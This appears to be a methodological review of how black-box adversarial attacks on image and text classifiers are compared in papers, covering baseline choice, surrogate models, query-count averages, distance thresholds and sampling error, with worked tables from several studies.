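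Their method, opportunistic target selection, runs the untargeted attack for a few iterations, sees which wrong label is in the lead, and then tries to raise the confidence in that label. The attack still stops at any wrong label. On ResNet-50, with 100 images and 10,000 iterations, the success rates were:

| Search | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 43% | 81% |
| Aimed at the leading wrong label | 70% | 94% |
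| Aimed at the label an untargeted run had drifted towards | 70% | 95% |

In another test, a randomly chosen target lowered the success rate to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack. So a targeted version of SimBA can look much stronger or much weaker than the untargeted one, depending only on how the target label is chosen. The exploration phase hardly matters for SimBA. In one test, the full method reached 80% and aiming at the runner-up label from the start reached 79%.

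The gain was much smaller on the other four ordinary classifiers, at most six percentage points for SimBA. The gain also depends on a weak untargeted objective. Tariolle and Yger deliberately ran Square Attack with an objective that considers only the correct label. With its usual objective, which compares the correct label with the strongest wrong one, Square Attack succeeded on 98.7% of images with 15,000 iterations, with or without target selection. Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, did not benefit either, and its success rate on the classifier VGG-16 fell from 49% to 41%.

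The budgets were equal in iterations but not necessarily in queries. SimBA uses one or two queries per iteration, about 1.4 to 1.5 on average, and the targeted and untargeted versions may need the second query at different rates. Unequal query counts are unlikely to explain a difference of 27 images out of 100, but they could matter for the smaller gaps.

Hard-label attacks may not show the same effect. The attacker cannot see which wrong label is in second place, and the attack measures distance directly, so it cannot spread confidence across several wrong labels. Along any fixed direction, the distance to a chosen wrong label is at least as long as the distance to the first wrong label. Targeting one label might still make the search steadier, because the attack would not switch between classes whose boundaries lie in different directions, but this would have to be tested separately.

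Evidence from hard-label attacks suggests that a method designed for targeted attacks can be a useful untargeted baseline. Yuan and colleagues adapted GuidedRay by replacing the target images with noisy copies of the original, testing up to 50 directions and accepting any wrong label. On ImageNet, its success rate within 5,000 queries was nearly the same as that of RayS (93.9% against 93.4%). On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, its success rate within 1,000 queries was higher (28.5% against 23.0%).

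### Fair ways to include both

The simplest solution is to give each goal its own table, with the same threshold and budget in both if possible. Authors often relax the settings for targeted attacks because the results would otherwise be mostly zeros. Zheng and colleagues raised their query limit tenfold for this reason, and they doubled the threshold for transfer attacks. Relaxing the settings is reasonable within a targeted table, but it makes the two tables even less comparable.

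Separate tables also help because methods that perform similarly on one goal can differ widely on the other. Suya and colleagues recommend including targeted attacks because they regard untargeted attacks on ordinary classifiers as mostly solved. In the DenseNet-121 experiment of Cai and colleagues, BASES succeeded on more than 99% of images both with and without a target, while the older attack ODS succeeded on 99.0% without a target and 49.7% with one. The advice fits hard-label attacks less well. In the ImageNet test of Yuan and colleagues at ε = 0.03, four of the six attacks succeeded on about 20% of images or fewer even without a target.

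Another option is to convert the baseline. Converting a targeted attack to an untargeted one is usually easy, because the attacker can accept any wrong label and start from noise. The other direction requires a picture of the target class and a way for the method to use it, and RayS-T shows that this can go badly. A paper should say how it chose the target, how many pictures each attack received, how the converted attack starts and whether anyone retuned its settings. Reporting how often the converted attack found a starting point also helps readers tell a poor search from a failed start.

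An experimenter can also apply the formula for the minimum by running a targeted attack towards several labels and keeping the nearest success, but all the runs must share one budget. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 10,000 queries allows about 1,100 for each of the nine wrong labels, but on ImageNet it allows only ten for each of the 999. Trying five ImageNet labels would leave 2,000 queries for each, and with that many, HopSkipJump's mean targeted distance on Inception-v4 was 79.00. The best of the five runs would have to fall unusually far below that mean to match the 11.65 that the untargeted version reached with 10,000 queries.

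A version that uses fewer queries runs a binary search of about ten queries towards one picture of each candidate class, then uses the rest of the budget on the class with the nearest boundary. With 20 candidate classes, the selection takes about 200 queries. The attack's total should count these and any queries used to check the pictures.

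## Leaving a baseline out: the reasons given and the effect on the conclusion

Nobody can test a new attack against all the older ones, since Suya and colleagues found 164 for their survey. Xu and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues each compare their new attack with between five and thirteen baselines in their main comparisons, and only HopSkipJump appears in all three. So readers can't tell which of the three new attacks is strongest, and each result depends partly on which older attacks were left out.

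### The wrong goal or the wrong norm

Xu and colleagues do not test RayS, which they describe as limited to untargeted ℓ∞ attacks. Their own experiments use the ℓ2 norm and include both targeted and untargeted attacks. Leaving RayS out of the targeted results is fair, since it rarely finds a direction that reaches a chosen label. For the untargeted results, the only remaining reason to leave it out is the difference in norm.

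Whether the norm is a good reason to leave out RayS depends on how the results are measured. RayS changes every value in the image by the same amount r, so its ℓ2 distance is r√d (or slightly less if some values reach 0 or 1). Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if its ℓ2 distance is below √(0.001 × d), or about 0.0316√d. Any image that RayS finds within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.03 has an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.03√d, so it would count as a success in their experiments, whatever the image size. In the untargeted ImageNet test of Yuan and colleagues, RayS got within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.03 on 93.4% of images after 5,000 queries. That test used a different classifier, but it suggests that RayS could have had a high success rate in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

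RayS would probably look much weaker in a table of mean distances. On Inception-v4, an ℓ∞ distance of 0.03 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of 15.5. QEBA's mean ℓ2 distance after 10,000 queries was 3.66. To match it, RayS would have to change each value by only about 0.007, less than two steps on the 0–255 colour scale.

When a paper leaves out an attack because of its norm, a reader can ask whether a success under that norm would also count under the paper's own threshold. Authors can also choose different baselines for each norm, as Liu and colleagues did when they added SurFree, Tangent and CGBA to their ℓ2 tests.

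A method can also be missing from only part of a table. Xu and colleagues report only untargeted results for GeoDA and SQBA, which combines HopSkipJump's estimates with surrogate gradients. The targeted cells for both contain a dash, with no explanation in the table. It could mean that the attack has no targeted version, that nobody ran it, or that it failed. In the abstract, they claim to surpass 13 approaches, but the table has targeted results for only 11 of them.

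SQBA's missing results matter most for small query budgets. In the untargeted test on Swin Transformer, SQBA had a mean distance of 20.40 after 2,000 queries, compared with 29.26 for PARS-OPT with the same surrogate. PARS-OPT was slightly ahead by 4,000 queries.

### Resources that the other attacks lack

Yuan and colleagues exclude three attacks that use surrogate models (SQBA, Prior-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT) and one, DEAL, that trains a model of decision boundaries in advance. They explain that these attacks need resources that GuidedRay and its baselines do not have. This is a good reason to leave them out of a comparison of which attack works best without a surrogate. The exclusion is harder to defend in an estimate of how easily an attacker could fool a particular model, because a real attacker would use any surrogate that helped.

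How realistic it is to assume that an attacker has a surrogate model depends on the model under attack. Suya and colleagues point out that developers now release many high-performing image models, but attackers may not find suitable models in other fields, especially security-critical ones.

Surrogates can make a large difference. In the untargeted Inception-v4 results of Xu and colleagues, Sign-OPT had a mean distance of 8.79 after 10,000 queries. Prior-Sign-OPT, a version that also uses surrogate gradients, reached 5.84 with one surrogate and 4.20 with two. Adding the second surrogate reduced the distance by more than a quarter, so "uses a surrogate" doesn't describe an attacker's resources precisely enough.

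The choice of surrogate also matters. Liu and colleagues argue that surrogate-aided attacks become much weaker when the surrogate and the target have different architectures, and the results of Xu and colleagues support this. On Swin Transformer, Prior-OPT with the convolutional network ResNet-50 as its surrogate reached a distance of 9.62, hardly better than Sign-OPT's 9.90 without any surrogate. Adding a second surrogate, ConViT, which is a transformer with some convolutional features, lowered the distance to 4.90. Someone who tested Prior-OPT only with ResNet-50 could easily conclude that it was a poor baseline.

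Training data can be an extra resource too. In *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the PSBA attack is more query-efficient than earlier methods, but add that it requires a generative model trained on additional data. They don't include PSBA among their six baselines. They don't explicitly give the data requirement as their reason, but it would be a fair reason if the attacker had no such data, though one who already had it might still prefer PSBA.

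A new attack may also have resources that the baselines lack. Yuan and colleagues gave every baseline except RayS the target-class picture that GuidedRay used, and tested RayS with one separately.

### Code, time and money

Researchers sometimes leave out an attack because they cannot get it to work. Suya and colleagues wanted to test a score-based attack whose published success rate was higher than the one they had obtained with BayesOpt. The published code ran extremely slowly and the attack did not succeed. Its authors did not respond to questions, so Suya and colleagues used BayesOpt instead. Because they described what they tried, readers know that a potentially stronger attack is missing and that the paper did not show it to be weak.

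For many hard-label attacks, missing code is no longer a good reason to leave out a baseline. Ma and colleagues released code for Prior-OPT and all of its baselines, and Xu and colleagues refer readers to the same collection. If a new comparison omits an attack in this collection, readers can reasonably expect a different explanation.

Cost is a better reason for leaving out a baseline when the target is a commercial service. Liu and colleagues tested their attack, DPAttack, on image-labelling services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga. Because the queries were expensive, they compared it only with ADBA, which they describe as the strongest baseline in their earlier experiments. On Google's service, at an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.05, ADBA succeeded on 53% of images and the two versions of DPAttack on 91% and 100%.

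ADBA was not the strongest baseline at every budget, though. These are some of the success rates from the paper's ImageNet test on ResNet-50:

| Query limit | ADBA | RayS | Bounce, targeted start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 22.5% | 16.5% | 17.0% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% | 89.5% | 22.0% |

Bounce did better than ADBA with at most 20 queries, and ADBA was well ahead with 100 or more. In the commercial test at a threshold of 0.05, ADBA's successful attacks on three of the four services took only 26 to 28 queries on average, which is close to the point where ADBA overtakes Bounce. DPAttack's lead over ADBA is large enough that Bounce might not have come close either, but a small extra test with Bounce would have been useful. A test on fewer images could have included both baselines at about the same cost.

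### Already beaten elsewhere

Researchers who compare a new attack with only the strongest earlier baseline assume that the ranking of the earlier attacks will stay the same in the new test. They make a similar assumption when they leave out an attack because a newer one has beaten it in another paper.

An older attack can still be the strongest baseline. In the untargeted Inception-v4 test of Xu and colleagues, CGBA-H (2023) was slightly ahead of QEBA (2020) at 2,000 and 4,000 queries, but from 6,000 queries onwards QEBA had the smaller mean distance. At 10,000 queries, QEBA was the strongest of all the attacks that did not use a surrogate, so a comparison that kept only the newer method would have left out the hardest baseline to beat in that part of the table.

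Liu and colleagues found another case in which a newer attack lost its advantage on different classifiers. ADBA was clearly better than RayS on the ordinary ResNet-50 classifier at small query budgets. On classifiers trained to resist attacks, with up to 1,000 queries, ADBA succeeded on 45.0% of ImageNet images and RayS on 44.5%. On CIFAR-10, ADBA succeeded on 20.0% and RayS on 20.5%. Each test used 200 images, so each difference is a single image.

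Leaving out a competitor does not always change the conclusion, but its effect can't be known without running the comparison. The paper that introduced BayesOpt did not compare it with RayS, which had appeared at the same conference a year earlier. When Suya and colleagues ran both attacks, BayesOpt was still ahead at small query budgets, the setting it was designed for. But when they repeated the experiment with confidence scores, the score-based version of BayesOpt did worse than Square Attack at both equal queries and equal running time.

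### No reason at all

Papers sometimes omit a baseline without explaining why. Yuan and colleagues discuss AHA and CGBA in their review of earlier work but do not test them. Neither attack needs a surrogate, so the paper's stated reason for leaving attacks out does not apply to them.

The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that both would have been demanding competitors. These are the mean ℓ2 distances for targeted attacks after 4,000 queries:

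| Attack | Inception-v4 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 60.90 | 39.26 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.33 | 35.98 |
| Tangent | 47.07 | 31.92 |
| CGBA-H | 37.82 | 27.83 |
| AHA | 36.09 | 28.04 |

The first three attacks are baselines in the GuidedRay paper, and the last two did better on both models. Yuan and colleagues measured success under ℓ∞, so the order might differ in their experiments. Still, "better than five representative attacks" is a safer summary of their results than "better than existing surrogate-free attacks".

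In the same paper, Yuan and colleagues also leave RayS out of their targeted tests on defended CIFAR-10 models, though they include it in those on ordinary models. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, RayS was the best baseline at 500 and 1,000 queries, with success rates of 5.2% and 14.1%. Against the defended models, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images within 5,000 queries, and the best of the four remaining baselines succeeded on 1.3%. It isn't clear whether RayS would have come closer to GuidedRay's rate.

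The untargeted comparison, however, includes RayS, even though this weakened the main result. On ImageNet, GuidedRay led RayS by only half a percentage point after 5,000 queries. Without RayS, the next best attack would have been Bounce with 20.1%, and GuidedRay would have led by 73.8 points.

### Re-ranking a published table

The untargeted Inception-v4 results of Xu and colleagues make it possible to see what several other omissions would have done. Their basic attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum to the kind of search that Sign-OPT uses. Besides its current direction, the attacker keeps a second direction that builds up information from earlier steps. In each round, the attacker

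1. mixes the two directions to predict where the search is heading,
2. estimates the gradient at that predicted point, using signs as Sign-OPT does, and
3. uses the estimate to update both directions.

ARS-OPT-S draws its random test directions from a smaller space. PARS-OPT adds surrogate gradients, and PARS-OPT-S does both. The following table sorts all 21 results after 10,000 queries by the help each attack had, with the smallest mean distance first:

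| Help | Mean ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|
| None | Sign-OPT 8.79, ARS-OPT 9.30, GeoDA 9.69, Evolutionary 10.84, HopSkipJump 11.65, Tangent 11.69, SurFree 13.82 |
| Smaller search space | QEBA 3.66, ARS-OPT-S 3.92, CGBA-H 4.10, AHA 8.52 |
| One surrogate | PARS-OPT-S 3.54, PARS-OPT 3.82, Prior-OPT 4.03, Prior-Sign-OPT 5.84, SQBA 7.42, BBA 14.19 |
| Two surrogates | PARS-OPT 3.05, Prior-OPT 3.12, PARS-OPT-S 3.45, Prior-Sign-OPT 4.20 |

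Now remove one baseline at a time:

| Removed | Attacks compared | First with it | First without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | No surrogate, full space | Sign-OPT | ARS-OPT |
| Sign-OPT | No surrogate, any space | QEBA | QEBA |
| QEBA | No surrogate, any space | QEBA | ARS-OPT-S |
| QEBA | All | PARS-OPT | PARS-OPT |
| Prior-OPT | Two surrogates | PARS-OPT | PARS-OPT |

If the comparison had left out QEBA, ARS-OPT-S would have been the best surrogate-free attack at this budget. Leaving out Sign-OPT would have put plain ARS-OPT first only among the attacks that search the full space without a surrogate.

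The paper's main untargeted claim rests on PARS-OPT with two surrogates, not on either of these variants. It has the smallest distance in the column, 3.05. The fairest competitor, Prior-OPT with the same two surrogates, reached 3.12, so PARS-OPT is about 2% better at this budget. Without Prior-OPT, the best remaining baseline with two surrogates would have been Prior-Sign-OPT at 4.20. PARS-OPT would still have come first, but its lead would have appeared to be 27%, giving readers a very different idea of how much the new method adds.

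The 2% also understates the method's advantage in other settings. With 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, PARS-OPT reached a distance of 9.91 and Prior-OPT 13.42. With 10,000 queries on Swin Transformer, the distances were 3.23 and 4.90. Both methods again used the same two surrogates in each comparison.

For targeted attacks, the paper's claim does not depend on surrogates. ARS-OPT-S reached 7.38 on Inception-v4 after 20,000 queries, compared with 8.12 for AHA, the best baseline. Without AHA, the lead would grow from 9% to 20%.

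Sign-OPT is a particularly informative baseline because comparing against it shows what the momentum adds. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their method converges faster than Sign-OPT, with the error after T rounds shrinking in proportion to 1/T² rather than (ln T)/T. The proof assumes that g, the distance to the boundary along a direction, is smooth and convex (shaped like a single bowl), which nobody can guarantee for a real classifier. On Inception-v4 with an untargeted goal, ARS-OPT was slightly behind Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries onwards. On Swin Transformer it was ahead at every budget, with 7.21 against 9.90 at the end. Leaving out Sign-OPT would have hidden the one setting in which the momentum did not seem to help.

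### Three remedies

When a baseline uses a resource that the new attack lacks, authors can leave it out and say so, include it and mark the extra resource, or adapt it to use the same resources as the new attack.

The first option takes the least work and is fine for a narrow claim, but the restriction should then appear wherever the claim does. Yuan and colleagues explain in their experimental set-up that they exclude attacks with auxiliary models, but in the abstract they say only that GuidedRay outperforms "five state-of-the-art decision-based attacks". Someone who reads only the abstract may assume that those five included surrogate-aided attacks.

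Xu and colleagues chose the second option, and their marks for surrogates and smaller search spaces let readers compare attacks of the same kind, as in the groups above. The two marks differ because an attacker may not have a surrogate, while anyone can choose to search a smaller space. If a smaller space improves the new attack, authors could reasonably try it on the baselines too.

Marking also works for baselines that have less information than the new attack. A hard-label attack runs without changes on a model that returns confidence scores, because it uses only the predicted label. Beating it with an attack that uses the scores proves little. Suya and colleagues report success rates of about 20% for the best hard-label attack and almost 100% for score-based attacks within 10,000 queries. But if the new attack loses despite having more information, it isn't making good use of that information.

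The third option can reveal the most. Suya and colleagues tried it on a published claim about ODS-RGF, a score-based attack that uses gradients from four surrogates to choose its search directions. In the original paper, ODS-RGF needed fewer queries than Square Attack, but Square Attack had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues built a version that did, called Hybrid-Square:

1. Create an adversarial image using only the surrogates.
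2. Submit it to the target model, and stop if it succeeds.
3. If it fails, run Square Attack.

They tested all three attacks in the original paper's set-up:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as Square Attack, but more than ten times as many as Hybrid-Square. Surrogates clearly helped in this test, but ODS-RGF used them much less efficiently than Hybrid-Square, a simple combination of known methods. Suya and colleagues took the idea for that combination from a paper that appeared before ODS-RGF, so the ODS-RGF paper could have included the same baseline.

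The average of 117 queries is probably due more to the surrogates than to Square Attack. If a first-try success takes one query and every other image needs the usual 2,317, an average of 117 means that about 95% of images needed no search. With surrogates less similar to the target, more images would have reached the third step and the advantage could have been much smaller. Suya and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. It also used confidence scores, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hard-label attacks.

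The same idea suggests that the table of Xu and colleagues is missing a row for QEBA started from an adversarial image made on surrogates. PARS-OPT reached 3.05 with two surrogates, and QEBA reached 3.66 with none. Nobody knows how well QEBA would have done with those two. It might have gained less than one would expect, since PARS-OPT-S, which combines surrogates with a smaller search space, did worse at 10,000 queries than PARS-OPT with the same two surrogates.

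### When an adapted baseline is a straw man

The obvious objection to adapting someone else's attack is that a poor adaptation makes the attack look weaker than it is. Researchers who propose a new attack know it well and have a reason to tune it carefully, but they have much less reason to spend weeks improving a competing one.

Suya and colleagues ran into this problem when they adapted Square Attack to a model that returns a confidence score for only its top label. In a targeted attack, the target label usually doesn't start at the top, so the attacker gets no score for it. An older attack, NES, solves this by starting from an image of the target class and moving it closer to the original while keeping the target label on top. It moves the image closer whenever a measure of error falls below a fixed threshold.

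When Suya and colleagues copied this rule into Square Attack, it worked badly. They got better results with a threshold that started at 1 and halved after ten consecutive iterations without progress. This version clearly beat NES, with a success rate of more than 30% at a limit of 100,000 queries. If they had stopped after their first attempt, they would have underestimated Square Attack in this setting. Even the improved version mostly did worse than SignFlip, a hard-label attack that ignores the score, so a better adaptation was probably still possible.

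The objection matters much more when the adapted baseline loses than when it wins. Hybrid-Square, an adapted baseline, beat ODS-RGF, and a better adaptation could only have increased its lead. RayS-T, which Yuan and colleagues made by giving RayS a target-class image, lost to GuidedRay, and a more careful conversion might have done better. They reduce this concern by calling RayS-T "minimally modified" and showing the original RayS beside it. They use RayS-T mainly to test whether a single target image explains GuidedRay's advantage, and a minimal change suits that test.

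To make an adapted baseline more convincing, authors can first reproduce the original attack's published results, which rules out many programming errors. They can then give the baseline as many tuning runs as their own method, publish the code, and ask the original authors to check it. If the adaptation still performs worse than the unmodified attack, it is fairest to use the unmodified attack and note the difference in resources.

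Sometimes a baseline cannot be adapted at all. Suya and colleagues could not get a targeted success from BayesOpt within its query limit, so they limited that comparison to untargeted attacks and explained why. Reporting zero successes would have looked like a finding about BayesOpt, when the cause could equally have been the query limit or their set-up.

### Weak baselines in another field

Suya and colleagues say that attack papers often compare methods with unequal resources, but they don't measure how often. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow, and counted how often a related problem occurs there. Engineers normally solve these equations with standard numerical methods, and the main promise of machine learning is to solve them faster.

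The review found 76 articles claiming that a new method outperformed a standard numerical method on such a problem. Of these, 60 (79%) used a baseline that the reviewers considered weak. Some of those 60 claims may still be true, since the new method might also have beaten a strong baseline.

McGreivy and Hakim also found widespread signs of outcome reporting bias, where researchers tend to report the outcomes that favour their method, and publication bias, where studies with negative results are less likely to be published. Both make weak baselines harder to correct, because a researcher who finds that a new method loses to a strong baseline may never publish the result.

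The 79% figure can't be applied directly to adversarial attacks. Fluid researchers have well-established numerical methods to compare with, whereas the strongest hard-label attack depends on the goal, norm and budget. There are therefore more legitimate reasons to leave a method out of an attack paper, but a weak selection of baselines is also harder to notice.

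## How hard-label results are reported

Even with the right baselines, the outcome of a comparison depends on which test inputs are used and how the runs are summarized. Recent papers differ in both. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) ran more than a dozen black-box attacks against defended ImageNet classifiers. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attacked text classifiers by replacing words. The following table compares their choices with those of three other image papers. All five report success rates.

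| Paper | Test inputs | Query budgets | Threshold ε | Averages reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 1,000 images per dataset | 500 to 5,000 | 0.01 to 0.2 (ℓ∞) | Mean and median queries, successes only |
| Liu and colleagues | 200 images | 5 to 5,000 in the main ImageNet test | 0.05 (ℓ∞) | Mean and median queries, successes only |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 ImageNet or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | 10,000 untargeted, 100,000 targeted | 0.03 (ℓ∞, ImageNet) | Mean and median queries, successes only |
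| Djilani and colleagues | 5,000 ImageNet images | A base budget, then multiples of it | 4/255, about 0.016 (ℓ∞) | None |
| Guo and colleagues | 500 texts per dataset | 50 to 1,000, more for longer texts | None | Mean share of words changed and three other measures |

For untargeted attacks on ImageNet alone, the thresholds range from 0.016 to 0.05, so one paper allows changes about three times as large as another. Djilani and colleagues take both the smallest threshold and their 5,000 images from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers.

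The number of inputs used to calculate a success rate isn't always obvious. Yuan and colleagues select only images that the model classifies correctly. Otherwise, an untargeted attack would be counted as successful on images the model already gets wrong, even if it changed nothing. Guo and colleagues selected 500 texts per dataset, but their success rates against the language model BERT on IMDB, a set of film reviews, all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 268. Removing texts that BERT already misclassified is unlikely to explain a drop from 500 to 268, since BERT usually gets most of these reviews right.

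Zheng and colleagues build all their query attacks from the same four blocks of code, which choose a starting point, query the model, propose a change and decide whether to accept it. Two attacks then differ only in their core functions, which guards against the software differences that AttackBench revealed. But a common framework can also run an attack in a form its inventors never intended. Zheng and colleagues test most attacks under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, including some designed for only one of these norms.

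### Averages that leave out the failures

Yuan and colleagues list the average number of queries for each targeted attack on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 5,000. The last column of the table below adds an average over all images that counts each failure as 5,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 1,628 | 2,269 |
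| RayS | 38.9% | 1,664 | 3,702 |
| Tangent | 51.0% | 2,544 | 3,747 |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 2,556 | 3,734 |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 2,568 | 3,310 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.0% | 2,917 | 4,833 |

By the published average, RayS looks much faster than Bounce but, like Opt against Sign-OPT on MNIST, it also failed on far more images. For all images, the calculation is

- RayS: 0.389 × 1,664 + 0.611 × 5,000 ≈ 3,702
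- Bounce: 0.695 × 2,568 + 0.305 × 5,000 ≈ 3,310

Bounce moves from fifth place to second. It would stay ahead of RayS with any penalty above about 3,700 queries, not just 5,000, and every failed run had already used more than 3,700. A larger penalty would increase Bounce's lead because RayS failed more often.

RayS may still be faster on the images that both attacks solved. Checking this would require the results for each image, because the two published averages cover different sets.

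Medians over successes have the same flaw. RayS has a median of 1,302 queries and Bounce has 2,472. Over all images, RayS's median is above 5,000 because it failed on more than half of them. Bounce's is between 3,000 and 5,000 because its success rate passed 50% between those budgets. Unlike the mean, the median over all images requires no assumption about how many queries a failed attack would have needed, as long as the attack succeeds on at least half of the images.

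The untargeted ImageNet test of Liu and colleagues includes an even more extreme case. With a limit of 1,000 queries, Bounce with a targeted start had a median of 8 queries, against 36 for one version of DPAttack. But Bounce succeeded on 22.0% of images and DPAttack on 97.5%. The other version of DPAttack, which uses a fixed block size, passed 22% within ten queries. Liu and colleagues explain that DPAttack's average query counts sometimes exceed Bounce's because DPAttack also succeeds on difficult images, which take more queries.

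Zheng and colleagues combine the two measures when they compare how hard different models are to attack, dividing the mean number of queries over successes by the success rate. This penalizes failures too lightly because it counts a failed run as using only as many queries as an average successful one. For the CIFAR-10 results above, the ratio is about 4,280 for RayS and 3,690 for Bounce, a difference of 16%. Dividing all the queries by the number of successes, as Hansen and colleagues recommend, gives about 9,520 and 4,760. By this measure, RayS needs twice as many queries per success.

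### The area under the success curve

Yuan and colleagues also report the area under the graph of success rate against queries, up to 5,000, which covers a range of budgets instead of one. They divide the area by 5,000, so an attack that succeeded on every image immediately would score 1.

This area contains the same information as the average with failures included. An image solved after q queries adds to the success rate from q onwards, so it contributes 5,000 − q to the area. A failure contributes nothing. Averaging over the images and dividing by 5,000 gives

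area = 1 − (mean queries, with failures counted as 5,000) / 5,000.

For Bounce on CIFAR-10, this is 1 − 3,310/5,000 = 0.338, which matches the published area. GuidedRay's area is 0.546. The paper prints the area only for GuidedRay and the best baseline, but readers can calculate it the same way for any attack in the table, such as RayS, whose area is 0.26.

The area gives equal weight to every budget up to the limit. Budgets below 500 queries make up only a tenth of the range, so an attack that is excellent at 100 queries but then stalls gets little credit. Extending the range to 10,000 queries would favour attacks that improve late.

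Yuan and colleagues also report the number of queries needed to reach a fixed success rate, and the comparison again depends on which rate is chosen. Among the baselines on CIFAR-10, RayS needed the fewest queries to reach 20% (1,329), but Bounce needed the fewest to reach 30% (2,133). On CIFAR-100, GuidedRay needed 34% fewer queries than Bounce to reach 20% (2,628 against 3,990), but only 15% fewer to reach 30% (4,824 against 5,679).

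### Mean, median and squared distance

Papers that report distances must similarly choose between the mean and the median. Suppose one attack reaches distances of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 14 on five images, while another reaches 3 on all of them. The first attack has the smaller median (2 against 3) but the larger mean (4 against 3), because the single distance of 14 raises its mean without changing its median.

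Hard-label attacks often produce such outliers, because an attack that makes no progress is left with its starting image, which may be very far from the original. Whether these cases matter depends on the purpose. The median describes a typical image, while the mean is more sensitive to how often and how badly an attack gets stuck. Xu and colleagues report means and Chen and colleagues report medians, so their distances are not directly comparable.

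If an attack finds no adversarial example for an image, the distance for that image is infinite, and so is the mean over all images. Dropping the failures keeps the mean finite but brings back the problem with average queries. The median stays finite if the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

Zheng and colleagues use a third measure in their graphs of hard-label attacks, the mean squared error, which is the squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of values in the image. Squaring gives large distances extra weight in an average. For example, distances of 1 and 2.8 have a smaller mean than distances of 2 and 2, but a larger mean square (4.42 against 4). The graphs also include attacks run under the ℓ∞ norm, which are not designed to keep the squared error low, though one of them, RayS, still reached low errors quickly.

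### When the threshold picks the winner

When a paper counts successes at a distance threshold ε, an attack gets no credit for reducing the distance further once the distance is below ε. Zheng and colleagues varied the threshold for score-based attacks on ImageNet. At ε = 1/255, the best success rate was 31%. At 32/255, every attack except NES reached 100%, and NES reached 79%. Testing only at the larger threshold would show almost no difference between these methods.

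The threshold ε can also change how attacks rank. In the same benchmark, four transfer attacks designed to alter the meaningful features of an image did very well when ε was large. Their performance dropped more than that of the other attacks when ε was small, because their changes need to be fairly strong to affect the model.

Zheng and colleagues leave hard-label attacks out of this test. They argue that the threshold has no comparable role in attacks that start from a successful image, but it still determines which results count as successes. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of DPAttack on Tencent's image-labelling service. At a threshold of ε = 0.05, the version with a fixed block size succeeded on 67% of images, and the version that chooses its block size succeeded on 75%. At ε = 0.1, the fixed version succeeded on 100% and the other on 97%. The gap at ε = 0.1 could be chance,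 but the fixed version's disadvantage at ε = 0.05 did not carry over to the larger threshold.

An experimenter who stores the best distance after each query can calculate the success rate at every threshold without running the attack again. This works only if the attack continues after reaching ε. GuidedRay and RayS normally stop there, so their stored distances would be of little use for smaller thresholds.

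### How much of a gap could be chance

A success rate measured on 1,000 images is an estimate that would change slightly with a different 1,000. For a success rate p on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. With p = 0.4 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.55 percentage points, so the interval extends about 3 points either way. It extends 6.8 points with 200 images and 1.4 points with 5,000.

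Liu and colleagues tested 200 images, and their results are visibly noisy. HopSkipJump's success rate was 20.0% with a limit of 300 queries, 16.5% with 400 and 20.5% with 500. The fall from 20.0% to 16.5% is a difference of seven images. In a single set of runs, the number of successes can't fall as the query limit rises, so they evidently ran the attack separately for each limit.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the choice of images matters. They drew five sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, and repeated the attacks on each set. Results varied a great deal between individual images, but the averages for whole sets varied little and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. They conclude that one such set is enough. This is reasonable for the large gaps in their benchmark, but not for a gap of one point, since the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 1.6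 points with 1,000 images.

Sampling error also affects the number of queries needed to reach a fixed success rate. On CIFAR-100, GuidedRay's success rate rose from 21.6% at 3,000 queries to 30.4% at 5,000, or about 4.4 points per 1,000 queries. At that rate, an error of 2.8 points in either direction shifts the query count at which GuidedRay reaches 30% by more than 600. Its lead over Bounce at 30% was 855 queries.

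### Comparing attacks image by image

The difference between two attacks' success rates is usually more certain than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because both attacks are tested on the same images. An image that is difficult for both lowers both rates and leaves the difference unchanged.

Take the targeted ImageNet results of Yuan and colleagues, where GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of 1,000 images and HopSkipJump on 35.5%. The images on which both succeeded or both failed tell us nothing about which is better. What matters is how many images only GuidedRay solved, b, and how many only HopSkipJump solved, c. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

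√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The published rates show that b − c = 47, but not the value of either number. Here are three possibilities:

| Only GuidedRay | Only HopSkipJump | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0 | 3.4 to 6.0 points |
| 97 | 50 | 2.3 to 7.1 points |
| 259 | 212 | 0.5 to 8.9 points |

The last row shows what to expect if success with one attack were unrelated to success with the other, which makes the interval as wide as if each attack had faced its own random set of images. The first two rows have narrower intervals because the attacks more often succeed or fail on the same images. Zheng and colleagues found that some images resist every hard-label attack, so a fair amount of agreement is likely.

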